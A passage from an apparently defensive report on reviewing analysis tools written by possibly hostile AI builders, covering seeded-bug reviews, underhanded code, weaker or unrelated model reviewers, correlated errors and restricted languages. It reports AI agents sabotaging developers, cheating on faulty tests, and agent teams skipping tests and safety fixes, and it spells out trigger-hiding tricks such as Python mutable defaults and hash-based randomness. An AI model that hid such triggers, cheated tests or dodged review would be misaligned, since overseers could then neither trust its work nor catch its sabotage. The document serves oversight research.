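Computer security experts reviewed Pvote and found no bugs in its code, but they might have missed some. To test whether reviewers would find bugs, Yee and David Wagner, a computer scientist at Berkeley, deliberately inserted three into the code and gave reviewers that version.

Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013) reproduces Wagner's description of the review conditions, which gave the reviewers a good deal of help. They knew that a marked region of 100 lines contained at least one bug. They had an explanation of Pvote's design and a document arguing in detail why the program should be secure. They could also question the authors, who warned them to treat the answers as coming from adversaries who might lie. But to save time, the authors promised to answer truthfully any factual question that the reviewers could have checked independently,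 such as how a feature of Python works.

Testing before an election would probably not have caught the bug. Election officials commonly cast a few practice ballots, with at least one vote for each candidate, and compare the totals with what they entered. Wagner says he and Yee deliberately chose a bug that this test would miss.

The reviewers spent about 20 hours in total and found the two easier bugs, but nobody found the one the authors had classed as hard.

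Twenty hours for 100 lines is 12 minutes per line. At that pace, all of Pvote would take 92 hours, and the Diebold software would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. The linear tool would take a few minutes. So readers can give this much attention to a tool of up to a few hundred lines, but not to most of the code that a company's AI agents write.

Three bugs are too few to give a useful detection rate. If the reviewers had the same chance of finding each bug, finding two of three is consistent with a chance anywhere from about 9 to 99 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The review shows more clearly that experts can miss a bug in 100 lines even when they know those lines contain one and have reason to suspect the authors.

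A hostile builder could also make the reviewers' task harder than Yee and Wagner did. Wagner stresses that the original program was designed to be secure and that the backdoor was added as an afterthought. An AI that writes the whole tool can choose its structure, variable names and comments to help hide the trigger.

The reviewers' experience suggested that long reviews need breaks, or fresh readers for the most important parts. Reading at 12 minutes per line is tiring, and a reviewer who has just found 80 lines harmless may give the next 20 less attention.

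Reviewers can also misplace their trust, because they depend on explanations from the people who know the code, and nine correct explanations make a tenth easier to believe even if it is wrong. The authors' promise about factual questions suggests a rule for an AI builder: reviewers can use its explanations to decide where to look, but should accept only statements they could confirm without it. The same rule applies to comments in the code, which the builder also wrote.

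The reviewers also noticed that making code shorter can make it harder to read. Squeezing five simple steps into one dense expression reduces the line count but leaves the reader just as much to work out. A limit on length should therefore come with a limit on how much each line does. Spreading the linear tool over four lines, with a name for each intermediate result, would make it longer but slightly easier to check.

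The last lesson was that seeded bugs, which organizers insert deliberately, are useful in a review. They give reviewers something definite to look for and let users measure how much the reviewers miss.

### Students who knew the original program

Rice University's Hack-a-Vote exercise tested reviewers on more code and a wider range of sabotage. Dan Wallach, who runs the university's computer security lab, had students play dishonest programmers at a voting machine company and then the auditors who had to catch them. In an early run, pairs of graduate students had two weeks to sabotage a demonstration voting program of about 2,000 lines of Java. Each pair then had one week to examine two programs that other pairs had altered.

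The sabotage fell into four groups: changing the vote count, getting around passwords and access codes, revealing how people had voted, and disabling the machine. Some of it took effect only under conditions that the students expected testers not to try.

Two pairs of auditors examined each program. At least one pair found the sabotage in every case but one, and both pairs found it in about two-thirds of cases. Sometimes auditors noticed that code was wrong but did not work out what it would do. One change whose effect they missed could make a candidate disappear from the final count.

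We can use these numbers to estimate how much a second independent review helps. Suppose each pair has the same chance d of finding any given piece of sabotage, and the pairs succeed or fail independently. Both pairs then find it with probability d², so if d² is two-thirds, d is about 82 percent. A single pair misses the sabotage about 18 percent of the time, while both miss it with probability (1 − d)², or about 3 percent. This is at least consistent with the one case that everybody missed.

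The calculation fails if some sabotage is harder to find than the rest, because the second pair then tends to miss what the first pair missed. The hard bug in Pvote seems to have been an example. Several experts read the same 100 lines, and none found it.

Some evidence from ordinary software development also suggests that more readers help. In *A security perspective on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli (2016) studied reviews of the Chromium web browser and found initial signs that reviews with more than two reviewers identify security issues more often. The study was observational, so this result may partly reflect which changes attract more reviewers.

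The Rice students had already worked with the honest version of the program, an advantage that reviewers of a new analysis tool would not have. The rules barred them from comparing the two versions automatically, but they could rely on memory. The original was also clean and well commented, and the rules did not allow saboteurs to rewrite large parts of it. However, the auditors were students with other courses, and full-time professionals might have done better.

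Wallach later said of the exercise, in the Rice University news release *Hack-a-vote* (2008), that students "will often, but not always, find the hacks." He added that real voting software is much larger and more complex, and that there is little reason to believe official certification would catch this kind of sabotage. An employee of a company that reviewed the Diebold software thought it would be easy to hide malicious code there, with a 99.9 percent chance that nobody would find it. That figure is one person's estimate, but it is consistent with a finding in a CM Crossroads trade article that reviewers find defects less effectively as they are given more code to read.

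When an honest earlier version of an analysis tool exists, users should check later versions against it. In 2003 an attacker tried to insert a backdoor into the Linux operating system with code that differed from a harmless version by one easily missed character. The developers discovered the attempt because the change had not come through the proper channels. Users of an analysis tool can keep the version that their reviewers approved and have a program list every difference in later versions, so that the reviewers have to read only the changes and whatever the changes affect.

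### Experience and instructions

Reviewers vary a great deal, and it is hard to tell in advance who will do well. In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 web developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective.

Developers who reported more real flaws in that experiment also tended to report more flaws that did not exist. If users punish false alarms, reviewers may stay silent about odd code. When the tool is short, users can instead require the builder to remove or simplify any line that a reviewer questions, even if the reviewer can't show that it does harm.

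The instructions reviewers receive seem to matter more than their experience. In an online experiment with 150 participants, most of them with at least three years of professional experience, asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a checklist to that instruction did not significantly improve detection, even when the researchers had tailored it to the code and its flaws.

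Both experiments used types of flaw that usually arise by accident, which a reviewer can recognize from training. A trigger in an analysis tool may not resemble any standard vulnerability. Still, the effect of the instruction suggests that someone reviewing an untrusted builder's work should be told that the code may be deliberately wrong, not just asked to look it over.

### Developers in the middle of other work

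Most people who read AI-written code want to finish a task, so they check whether the code is good enough for that task rather than review its security. *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026) studied 107 developers in sessions of about five hours with an AI coding agent that sabotaged the work. The developers had no warning that it might do so, and 94 percent missed the sabotage. When a monitor warned about the code, 56 percent still accepted it.

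At first sight these results contradict the ones from Pvote and Rice, but the people involved were doing quite different things:

| | Pvote review | *Coding With "Enemy"* |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Security experts | Software developers |
| Their task | Find bugs in a marked region of 100 lines | Complete a long coding session |
| Expected sabotage | Yes | No |
| Time | About 20 hours between them | About five hours |
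| Result | Found two of three bugs | 94 percent missed the sabotage |

Some of the sabotage in the 2026 study also needed no trigger, so testing might have exposed it. The 94 percent figure therefore measures how often developers busy with other work fail to notice that their assistant is working against them, rather than how often people miss hidden triggers.

That situation may be more common for analysis tools, as Anthropic's warning about hurried teams suggests. A researcher who asks an agent for an attribution script and wants a graph the same day is more like the 107 developers than like Yee's reviewers. If each such user independently had a 6 percent chance of noticing sabotage, it would take 49 users to have a 95 percent chance that at least one would notice it.

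The response to the monitor's warnings is perhaps more worrying than the first figure. More than half the time, a warning did not turn a hurried user into a careful reviewer. A warning leaves the user to decide whether the monitor or the coding agent is right, often about code the user has not fully understood. A stricter procedure would take this decision away from the person who wants to use the tool. After a warning, nobody could run the code until a second person with no deadline to meet had explained the questioned lines.

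### Code that looks different from what it does

Code that appears to do one thing but does another can mislead even a patient reader. In *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code*, Wheeler (2020) examined how much of this deception simple rules and tools would catch. Wheeler left out code that is obviously hard to understand, since reviewers can reject it for that reason alone.

The samples came from the Obfuscated V Contest of 2004, in which programmers wrote vote counters in C or C++ that looked correct but miscounted. Wheeler found that such code can be hard to understand even for people who know it is malicious and have a hint about how the attack works. The contest's organizers published an explanation of every entry, but four of the explanations were wrong, misleading or inconsistent with the published code. One of those four entries contained no attack, which left 40 entries to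 analyze.

Five classes of deception accounted for 25 of the 40:

| Class of deceptive code | Entries | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Misused macros, which rewrite source code before compilation | 9 | Allow macros only where nothing else works, under strict rules |
| Letters that look like digits | 7 | Ban names that readers can confuse with numbers |
| Reading or writing outside the proper area of memory | 5 | Run the program with a memory checker |
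| Working code that looks like a comment | 2 | Reformat the code automatically and show comments in another color |
| An assignment that looks like a comparison | 2 | Turn on compiler warnings |

Compiler warnings also flagged several entries outside these classes. Together, the five countermeasures caught 30 of the 40 entries (75 percent). They should have caught one more, but missed it because of an apparent fault in the compiler's warning system. Wheeler judged that six of the remaining nine would look suspicious to a human reviewer, which left three that neither the countermeasures nor a reviewer would be likely to catch.

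Wheeler chose the countermeasures after studying the samples and acknowledges the objection that this makes the test unfair. The test shows that a few simple rules can catch many known tricks, but not that they would catch 75 percent of new ones. The contestants also wrote their code before the rules existed, so they had no reason to work around them. A builder who knows the rules can hide behavior without breaking them, so Wheeler suggests publishing some countermeasures and keeping the details of others private.

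Nine of the entries had a trigger and miscounted only on election day. The countermeasures caught seven of them because the programs used macros, confusing letters or memory errors to disguise what they were doing. No countermeasure flagged the date check itself. Two of the seven also produced compiler warnings, which do not depend on the date. Catching one of the seven depended entirely on the memory checker, which Wheeler did not run on every program. Such a checker reports only errors that occur while the program runs under it, so a tester might have to set the clock to election day to detect this one.

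One of the two programs that escaped detection was also the simplest. It ran different code on election day, and none of the five countermeasures caught it because a condition that depends on the date is valid code. Wheeler thought a reader would find the program suspicious because it contained a remarkable amount of duplicated code. He also noted that running every line in tests would expose it immediately.

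Rules about formatting and language features make conditions easier to recognize by removing some of the ways code can mislead, but a reader still has to ask why each condition is there.

The three entries that escaped both the countermeasures and suspicion looked like mistakes an honest programmer might make, such as checking for the same letter twice instead of checking for its lowercase and uppercase forms. All three miscounted regardless of the date, and Wheeler says good tests could expose every entry of that sort. But someone testing a vote counter has an oracle, because they know which votes went in. Someone testing an attribution tool usually has no oracle, and a mistake that happened to satisfy the metamorphic relations could get past both the tests and the reader.

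Most of these tricks would not work in the same form in ordinary Python. Sixteen of the 25 entries in the table depend on macros, unchecked memory or the confusion of assignment with comparison, which Python code largely avoids. But Python has its own traps, such as a sample that depended on a misleading comment. Wheeler opened it in an editor that colored comments differently and still did not notice the difference.

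The countermeasures can also fail if the builder attacks them. Wheeler warns that developers of formatting tools generally do not expect hostile input, and suggests compiling a program before and after reformatting to confirm that its meaning has not changed.

Code for specialized subjects is harder to review. Many winners of a similar contest for cryptographic code relied on technical weaknesses in the cryptography, so Wheeler concludes that specialists have to review such software in depth. The same problem arises with attribution, where a programmer who doesn't know the subject could confirm that a tool divides the model's output equally among the features and contains no odd conditions, without realizing that equal shares are the wrong answer.

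### Which gaps a reader can narrow

People who read a short tool can narrow the coverage gap the most, because they do not have to wait for a rare input. Tests can help them, since standard software can list every line that no test has run. If testers run the dishonest linear tool on random decimals, that list will almost certainly include the lines that make the swap. Even without knowing the trigger, the testers can ask why a tool that should multiply has lines that never ran. Tests that run every line prove less, since Read's formula passes even a stricter check on every gate.

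The environment gap is also fairly easy to narrow in a very short program. The linear tool needs only the weights and inputs, so a reader can reject it if it reads the clock, opens a file or uses the network. If a longer tool has good reasons to open files, the reader has to check how it uses each one. Ordinary programming languages also offer many indirect ways to get the same information.

How much reading the code narrows the relation gap depends on what the reader knows. For the linear model, the right formula is simple enough that a reader can check the code against it directly, without metamorphic relations. For a tool like SHAP, which often has to approximate its scores, the reader must know both what the scores should mean and which approximations are acceptable. For such a tool, a wrong formula with no trigger may be harder to notice than an odd condition.

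Reading the source code does not protect against a compiler that changes the program afterward. In a simple case, one of Wheeler's 40 entries had nothing wrong in its source code but miscounted because of an option given to the compiler. Reviewers can catch that trick by also reading the build instructions, but they cannot catch a dishonest compiler this way.

A short calculation shows how much reassurance a clean review should give. Let h be the probability, before the review, that the tool contains a trigger, and let d be the probability that the reviewers would find it. If they raise no false alarms, the probability that a tool with a clean review still contains a trigger is

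h(1 − d) / (1 − hd).

Suppose h is 10 percent. If d is two-thirds, as a very rough reading of the Pvote result suggests, a clean review lowers the probability to 3.6 percent. If d is 6 percent, as for the developers in the 2026 study, the probability only falls to 9.5 percent. None of these studies measured d for reviews of short analysis tools.

Users can estimate d for their own reviewers by seeding bugs, as Yee and Wagner did. They can insert triggers into honest tools of similar length, mix these with unaltered tools, and count how many triggers the reviewers find. If the reviewers find all n seeded triggers, users can be 95 percent confident that d is at least 0.05^(1/n), provided that each trigger is an independent test of the same ability. Finding three out of three would show only that d is at least 37 percent. To show that d is at least 95 percent, the reviewers would have to find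 59 out of 59. With d at 95 percent, a clean review would lower the 10 percent in the example to about 0.6 percent.

An organization could run such a test on ten-line tools in a few weeks. But the result applies only to triggers like the seeded ones, and the people who insert those can use only tricks they know. If the builder is better than they are at hiding triggers, its triggers will get past the reviewers more often than the test suggests.

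## Review by weaker or unrelated models

Few users can find an expert who can spend 12 minutes on every line. A language model can read a short tool in seconds, but the model that built the tool is a poor reviewer, because a model that planted a trigger would presumably not report it. Users can instead use a weaker model or an unrelated one, meaning a model that another company trained.

A weaker model is less able to cover for the model that built the tool, because doing so would require recognizing the trigger, deciding to hide it and giving a convincing false account of the code. It may still be able to review the code honestly, because reading code is easier than writing it. It is also cheap to run, so users can have it read every line many times.

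For the dishonest linear tool this is plausible, because the reviewer only has to notice that the code does more than multiply.

### Weaker models are not always better behaved

A model that cannot carry out a complicated deception may still do its job dishonestly. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail, and told them not to cheat to pass it. After agents saw one teammate's cheat marked as accepted, the share that cheated rose from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, an older model, and from 17% to 58% for the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The agents cheated openly, so the experiment did not measure skill at deception, but it gives no reason to think weaker models are harder to lead into cheating.

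An unrelated reviewer, such as a model from another company, has less of an obvious reason to protect a backdoor that would benefit successors of the model that wrote the tool.

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested a review system that will not run if the same company made the builder and the reviewer. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote steps of scientific programs, and models then reviewed them without seeing any tests. In one reading, GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 61.7% of the defective steps and 19.8% of the correct ones. Haiku, reviewing its own work in eight readings, flagged about 26% of the defective steps and 18% of the correct ones. Terra may be the better reviewer, so this does not prove that Haiku was lenient toward itself.

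### Reading is easier than writing, up to a point

In 2024, OpenAI tested whether models can usefully criticize code by training one, CriticGPT, to write critiques. CriticGPT caught more bugs in model-written code than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer of these nonexistent bugs than the model did alone.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the code reviewer OpenAI built after CriticGPT. CriticGPT had shaped the team's methods, but it was designed for simpler tasks and was not suitable for everyday use. The new reviewer can search a project's whole codebase and run code, and by October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company. It commented on 36% of the changes that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote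 entirely by itself. Authors changed their code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% for comments on human-written changes.

Trębacz and colleagues explain that reviewing code can take less computation than writing it, because a builder often has to search widely for a change that works, while a reviewer needs only one good guess about what is wrong and a way to check it. Their reviewer caught a large share of known serious bugs with a small fraction of the builder's computation. However, an earlier model had flagged the known bugs and people had confirmed them, so the test left out any bugs that model had missed. The reviewer's performance also fell faster on Codex's code than on human code when it had less computation to use.

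A builder can also make a tool's code much harder to read than to write, for example by hiding the trigger behind a hash. A weak model reviewer, like a human one, therefore needs the authority to reject any tool it cannot explain.

OpenAI tuned its reviewer to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many. Trębacz and colleagues say a comment should appear only if its expected benefit exceeds the effort of checking it plus the expected harm of a false alarm. Under the same rule, a reviewer of a short analysis tool should be far more suspicious. Suppose a comment takes 15 minutes to check, a false alarm wastes another 15, and finding a trigger saves 100 hours of research based on wrong answers. The comment is then worth making even if it has only a 0.5 percent chance of being right. If the bug would waste only one hour, the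 chance would have to be at least 40 percent.

### How much smaller models miss

Four 2026 studies compare smaller or weaker reviewers with stronger ones. Thornton (*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, 2026) gave eight models 100 short programs, each with one security flaw. Kumar, Bararia and Raj (*Bigger Isn't Always Better*, 2026) used 150 code changes, some with artificial bugs and some from real projects. Mahmud (*RTLReviewBench*, 2026) asked models to judge 228 small hardware designs, half of them faulty. Song (*When Does a Second Model Help?*, 2026) planted 150 errors in programs, tutorials and presentation scripts.

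| Study | Measure | Smaller or weaker reviewer | Larger or stronger reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thornton | Flaws found | Three open models: 53–72% | Five commercial models: 89–96% |
| Song | Errors found | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 20–24% | GPT-5.4: 38–40% |
| Kumar and colleagues | Flaws found | Claude Haiku 4.5: 29% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 25% |
| Mahmud | Designs judged correctly | Claude Haiku 5.5: 97% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 93% |

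A model's size alone is a poor guide to how well it reviews. In Kumar and colleagues' comparison, Haiku found more problems partly because it commented more freely, and a smaller share of its comments were right (49% against 56%). Users who want a weak reviewer have to measure how well it does, for example by planting bugs for it to find, as Yee and Wagner did with human reviewers. The choice of planted bugs affects the result. On the same 42 hardware designs, Mahmud's reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones, each made by changing a single operation. A test with crude triggers would therefore overstate the reviewers' ability.

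None of the bugs in these four studies was a trigger that a builder had designed to escape review. *research sabotage in ml codebases* comes closer, with flaws deliberately planted in nine machine-learning research projects. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.77, meaning it had a 77% chance of rating a randomly chosen sabotaged project as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing would score 0.5. The model's top suggested fix addressed the planted flaw 42% of the time. People with help from a model scored 0.68 and 38% on the same measures. A research project is much longer than a ten-line tool, but these are weak results for reviewers who knew that half the projects were sabotaged.

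### Bugs that have already passed the tests

Mahmud and Dong seem to disagree about how often model reviewers miss bugs. Eleven of Mahmud's 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs. Their usual mistake was rejecting good designs, which they did 2% to 59% of the time, often because they misapplied a rule of the hardware language or invented a requirement. In Dong's main experiment, on short Python functions, a single reading by GPT-5.6 Terra caught only 10.7% of the defective code.

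Dong selected for hard cases, in which every defective function had passed the tests its builder could see but failed a hidden set. A tool with a trigger has also passed its users' tests, so Dong's low figure is probably the more relevant warning.

Repeated readings of the code helped less than independent readings would have, because a model that overlooks a line once tends to overlook it again. Eight readings together caught 30.0% of the defects and flagged 16.0% of the correct functions. If each reading had an independent 10.7% chance of catching any given defect, eight would have caught about 60%. Mahmud ran three models five times on every design, and each model gave the same verdict all five times for 93–94% of designs. Majority voting did not improve accuracy.

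Changing the reviewer's instructions made more difference than adding another reading. Dong added a sentence telling the reviewer to look for what the visible tests did not cover, and a single reading then flagged 25 of 56 defective functions instead of 10. The false alarm rate also rose by 12.5 percentage points, though that increase could be due to chance. Mahmud found that GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86% when it had to trace a design's logic before giving its verdict. Asking for the same reasoning after the verdict did not help.

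### Five reviewers with a shared blind spot

If a model repeats the same mistakes when it rereads, users can try several different models. Suppose each of five models finds 60 percent of triggers. If their misses are independent, the probability that all five miss a given trigger is 0.4⁵, or about 1 percent.

Now suppose that one trigger in five is beyond all of them, and that each reviewer independently finds any other trigger 75 percent of the time. Each still finds 60 percent overall, because 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. But the probability that all five miss is now 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25⁵, or about 20 percent. More reviewers hardly change it:

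| Reviewers | All miss, independent errors | All miss, one trigger in five beyond them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 21% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 20% |

If a tool has a 10 percent chance of containing a trigger before review, five clean reviews lower that chance to about 0.1 percent when the reviewers' errors are independent, but only to 2.2 percent when they have the shared blind spot.

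The correlation between any two reviewers' misses in this example is 0.375, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always miss the same triggers. Real models' errors can be at least that correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

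Kohli converts the correlation into an effective number of independent judges. With k judges and an average correlation φ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Nine judges with a correlation of φ = 0.39 provide about as much information as 2.2 independent judges, five provide about as much as 2, and no number can provide more than 2.6 would. These figures do not directly give the chance that every reviewer misses a trigger, which also depends on how difficulty varies across triggers. If triggers ranged smoothly from easy to hard instead of falling into two groups, all five reviewers would miss about 12 percent of the time at a correlation of 0.375.

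Choosing models from different families reduces shared errors but does not eliminate them. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in a random training setting had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) raises the same concern about code, citing work in which models with similar training produced the same plausible but wrong programs.

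Song's experiment found a similar pattern in review. Two reviews by Claude, the model that had written the material, together found 64 of the 150 planted errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85. If the two models' misses had been independent, the mixed pair would have found about 96. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so some of the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer. Song also could not verify the original output behind the Claude reviews.

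Users can measure how much the reviewers' misses overlap by giving every reviewer the same seeded triggers and counting the ones that all of them miss. They should also act on any single flag instead of taking a vote. If five independent reviewers each find 60 percent of triggers, a majority will flag a given trigger only 68 percent of the time. Acting on any flag produces more false alarms. In Dong's experiment, 20 readings across three model families caught 48.2 percent of the defects but flagged 36.0 percent of the correct functions. That false-alarm rate would be intolerable for a large codebase but is reasonable for a short tool, where the builder can rewrite a questioned line in a minute.

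### Wrong answers that agree with one another

A model that reads the code can also calculate what the answer should be, which makes it useful against the relation gap. Dong tested this with small scientific results. In 49 cases, the report, the results file and the program's log contradicted one another. In another 25, the same wrong number appeared in all three. An ordinary program that traced each number to its source caught all 49 contradictions but none of the 25 consistent errors. A model reviewer caught 23 of the 25, usually by working out the result from the code, though two of those catches relied on faulty calculations.

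The linear tool's swapped scores (4, 1, 6) are a consistent error of this kind. They satisfy all four original relations, but a reviewer can detect the error by multiplying 3 by 2, which shows that feature 1 should have scored 6.

This works when the calculation is small enough to do by hand. In a separate test on data tables, Dong's reviewer missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows and all 20 with one column shuffled, which it could have found only by comparing many rows. The reviewer also has to know what the right answer should be. Every model in the first three families missed the same 57 defective Python functions, and two models that later examined these cases judged that 44 of the written descriptions didn't specify what the function should do. A reviewer of an attribution tool has the same difficulty if nobody has defined what counts as a feature's contribution in a model that multiplies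 features together. Model reviewers, like human readers, also don't close the toolchain gap.

### What the reviewer should see

A reviewer that reads the builder's explanations may adopt the builder's view of the code. Thornton tested a simple version of this by adding comments that falsely vouched for flawed programs. Detection rates rose or fell by about five percentage points or less, and no change was statistically significant for any of the eight models.

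That is encouraging, but it covers an easier case than a hidden trigger. The comments were fixed in advance, so no builder adapted them to a particular reviewer. Many of the flaws were familiar types that a model can recognize whatever the comments claim. Thornton cites research in which misleading text in programs lowered models' accuracy by 23% on average on tasks that required reasoning about what the code did. Judging whether an attribution formula is right seems closer to those tasks.

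Thornton also compared four defenses, using 57 cases in which a model had missed a flaw in a program with misleading comments:

- Giving the model the results of static analysis, in which a program scans source code for known kinds of error, recovered 27 of the 57 and raised overall detection to 96.9%.
- Having the model read the code once with comments and once without recovered 20, for 96.1% overall.
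- Removing the comments recovered 17, for 93.2% overall, but one model did worse without them.
- Warning the model about suspicious comments recovered none.

The comparison favors static analysis because Thornton first checked that static analysis could find every flaw in the set. Thornton also did not measure false alarms, which any of the defenses could have increased.

Users can have the reviewer read an analysis tool's code without comments first and record its objections, then read it again with the comments. They should still give the reviewer their own description of what the tool must do. Song gave reviewers only the finished work, without the original request, and saw small gains for the two weaker models and none for the strongest, but did not test whether these differences were more than chance. Many of the misses in Dong's experiment came from missing requirements, which is a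 stronger reason to supply them. Users have to write the description themselves, because a builder could describe the wrong formula.

### Training the builder to write for a weak reader

Developers can train the builder to write work that a weak reviewer can check, instead of improving the reviewer. OpenAI tried this in 2024 with prover-verifier games, on grade-school math problems with known answers. A small model, the verifier, learned to judge whether a solution was correct. A stronger model, the prover, learned two roles, one writing correct solutions that the verifier would accept and the other writing wrong solutions that it would accept. The researchers then trained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process.

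Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover's solutions became more accurate. People with little time also found these solutions easier to check, although no person had taken part in the training. The wrong solutions became harder for people to catch. The experiment therefore supports the idea that code a weak model can follow will also be easier for people to follow, as long as the builder is trying to help. The training required known answers, which developers have for linear models but not for most attribution problems.

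In later work at OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues keep the checker that trains their coding model separate from the reviewer that developers use. They warn that a builder trained too hard to pass a checker may learn habits that make later review worse, such as overly cautious or stylized writing. A user who cannot retrain the builder can still apply the idea by asking a weak model to explain every line of a tool and sending back any line the weak model explains incorrectly.

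### Keeping reviewers apart

Several reviewers are better than one only if they don't copy one another or leave the work to one another. Two studies from November 2026 suggest that groups of agents make both mistakes. The studies tested agents that produced work, not agents that reviewed it, so applying the findings to reviewers is an inference.

In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but this did not stop cheating from spreading. The cheats stayed in a record that other agents could read, nearly all labeled as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them went on to cheat. The influence was weaker without shared context. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's written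 notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

These results favor giving each reviewer a new session with the tool and the users' description of its task, but without other reviewers' opinions or earlier versions of the tool. Users should collect all the verdicts before anyone marks the tool as accepted. In Vaid's teams, 20% of agents still cheated after an honest agent's warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record already listed it as accepted.

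Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that agents in teams also check less than agents working alone. In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while keeping costs down. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for a program built by a team of one manager and eight programmers than for one built by a single agent. The teams were less likely to test the whole program and less likely to fix a danger they had noticed. Differences in testing, noticing dangers and attempting fixes accounted for 84% of the gap across the five Claude models in the study. The link was weaker in a second task, building a news recommender.

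Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. The most dependable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the whole system and authorized to change any part of it.

Reviewers that are told about one another might each leave a difficult line for another to check. Running each reviewer in a separate session, with no mention of the others, avoids this. Someone still has to collect the objections and refuse the tool until the builder has answered them. Hurried developers often accept code despite a correct warning, so that person should not be the one waiting to use the tool.

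## Languages that leave no room for a hidden condition

Any reviewer, human or AI, can overlook a trigger. Users can depend less on reviewers if they require the builder to write the tool in a restricted language that lacks the features a trigger needs. A small checking program then rejects any tool that uses features outside the language. The checker only has to recognize forbidden features, so the builder can't get them accepted by making them look harmless. Stricter languages exclude more triggers but also more legitimate tools.

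### Output that depends only on the input

The mildest restriction denies a tool access to the clock, random numbers, files, the network and any memory of earlier runs. A tool for the linear model can then base its scores only on the weights and inputs the user supplies, so nobody can write the version that starts swapping scores after 1 March 2027.

Ordinary Python offers less obvious ways around such a rule that don't require opening a file or importing a library. If the builder begins the tool with `def scores(w, x, seen=[])`, Python creates the list `seen` once and keeps it between calls. The tool can add an item at each call and start swapping scores when the list reaches 10,000 items, by which time the testers have probably finished. Python's `hash` function, which turns text into numbers, normally gives different results each time the program starts, so a tool can use it as a source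 of random numbers.

Yee wrote Pvote, the voting program whose reviewers missed a planted bug, in a small subset of Python called Pthin. Pthin programs run in an ordinary Python interpreter, but they use few enough features that a reader can find every place where information enters. In Pvote, the only sources should be the ballot file and the voter's actions. A reader who finds no others can conclude that the program cannot detect that it is election day.

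Joe-E, a restricted form of Java, has an automatic checker for rules of this kind. As Mettler, Wagner and Close explain in *Joe-E* (2010), a Joe-E program can use only the files and other outside resources that its caller gives it, whereas a Java program can open any file by naming it. Variables shared across the whole program must hold values that never change, so one run cannot store anything in them for the next.

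A reader can therefore see from the first line of a Joe-E function what the function can depend on. Mettler and colleagues give the example of an image viewer that downloads a plugin from an untrusted source to read a new file format. The plugin receives a list of bytes and returns a picture, and the checker confirms that it keeps no changeable data of its own, so each call is independent of the others. The worst a hostile plugin can do to the user's images is decode one wrongly. Similarly, an analysis tool that receives only weights and inputs can still return wrong scores, but it must return the same scores in testing as in use when the weights and inputs are the same.

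Several of Joe-E's other rules remove indirect sources of information that a hidden condition could use. Programs cannot catch errors such as running out of memory, because doing so could reveal something about the computer they are running on. They also cannot use Java's default way of turning an object into text, because that text includes a number that can change between runs.

Joe-E's weak point is the list of library functions that its programs may call, which its designers had to compile by hand. One Java function looks safe because it finds a file inside a given folder, but if the program supplies an empty value instead of a folder, it lets the program open any file on the computer. Mettler and colleagues replaced it with a version that checks for the empty value. They call the need to judge which functions are safe a substantial weakness, and mention that a review of a similar list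 for an earlier language, E, found several unsafe functions that E's designers had allowed.

This restriction does not hinder honest builders much. The Joe-E team converted a library for reading web pages, more than 10,000 lines long, to Joe-E and wrote about 13,000 of a web server's 17,000 lines in it. They did not find the restrictions a serious problem, though they expected most programmers to need training.

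If the list is correct, a language like Joe-E closes the environment gap. It doesn't prevent a condition on the weights, so the original dishonest tool passes the checker. A tool can also still recognize a test from its input if the testers always use the same well-known dataset. Testers can reduce this coverage problem by drawing test inputs from the same source as real ones.

### Programs that must finish

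A stricter language also guarantees that every program ends. This rules out one possible payload, running forever on the models the tool's builder wants to protect. It also makes programs easier to analyze, because each has a limited number of paths.

The best-known example is eBPF, which lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. A mistake there could crash or expose the whole computer, so a part of the kernel called the verifier examines each program before it runs. The Linux kernel's *eBPF verifier* documentation describes two steps. The verifier first checks the program's layout and rejects loops and unreachable instructions. Then it follows every possible path from the first instruction, tracking what each storage location could contain. It rejects a program that reads a location before writing to it, uses memory outside its permitted area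 or calls a function with unsuitable arguments. Newer kernels accept loops that the verifier can follow to the end within a limit of about a million instructions.

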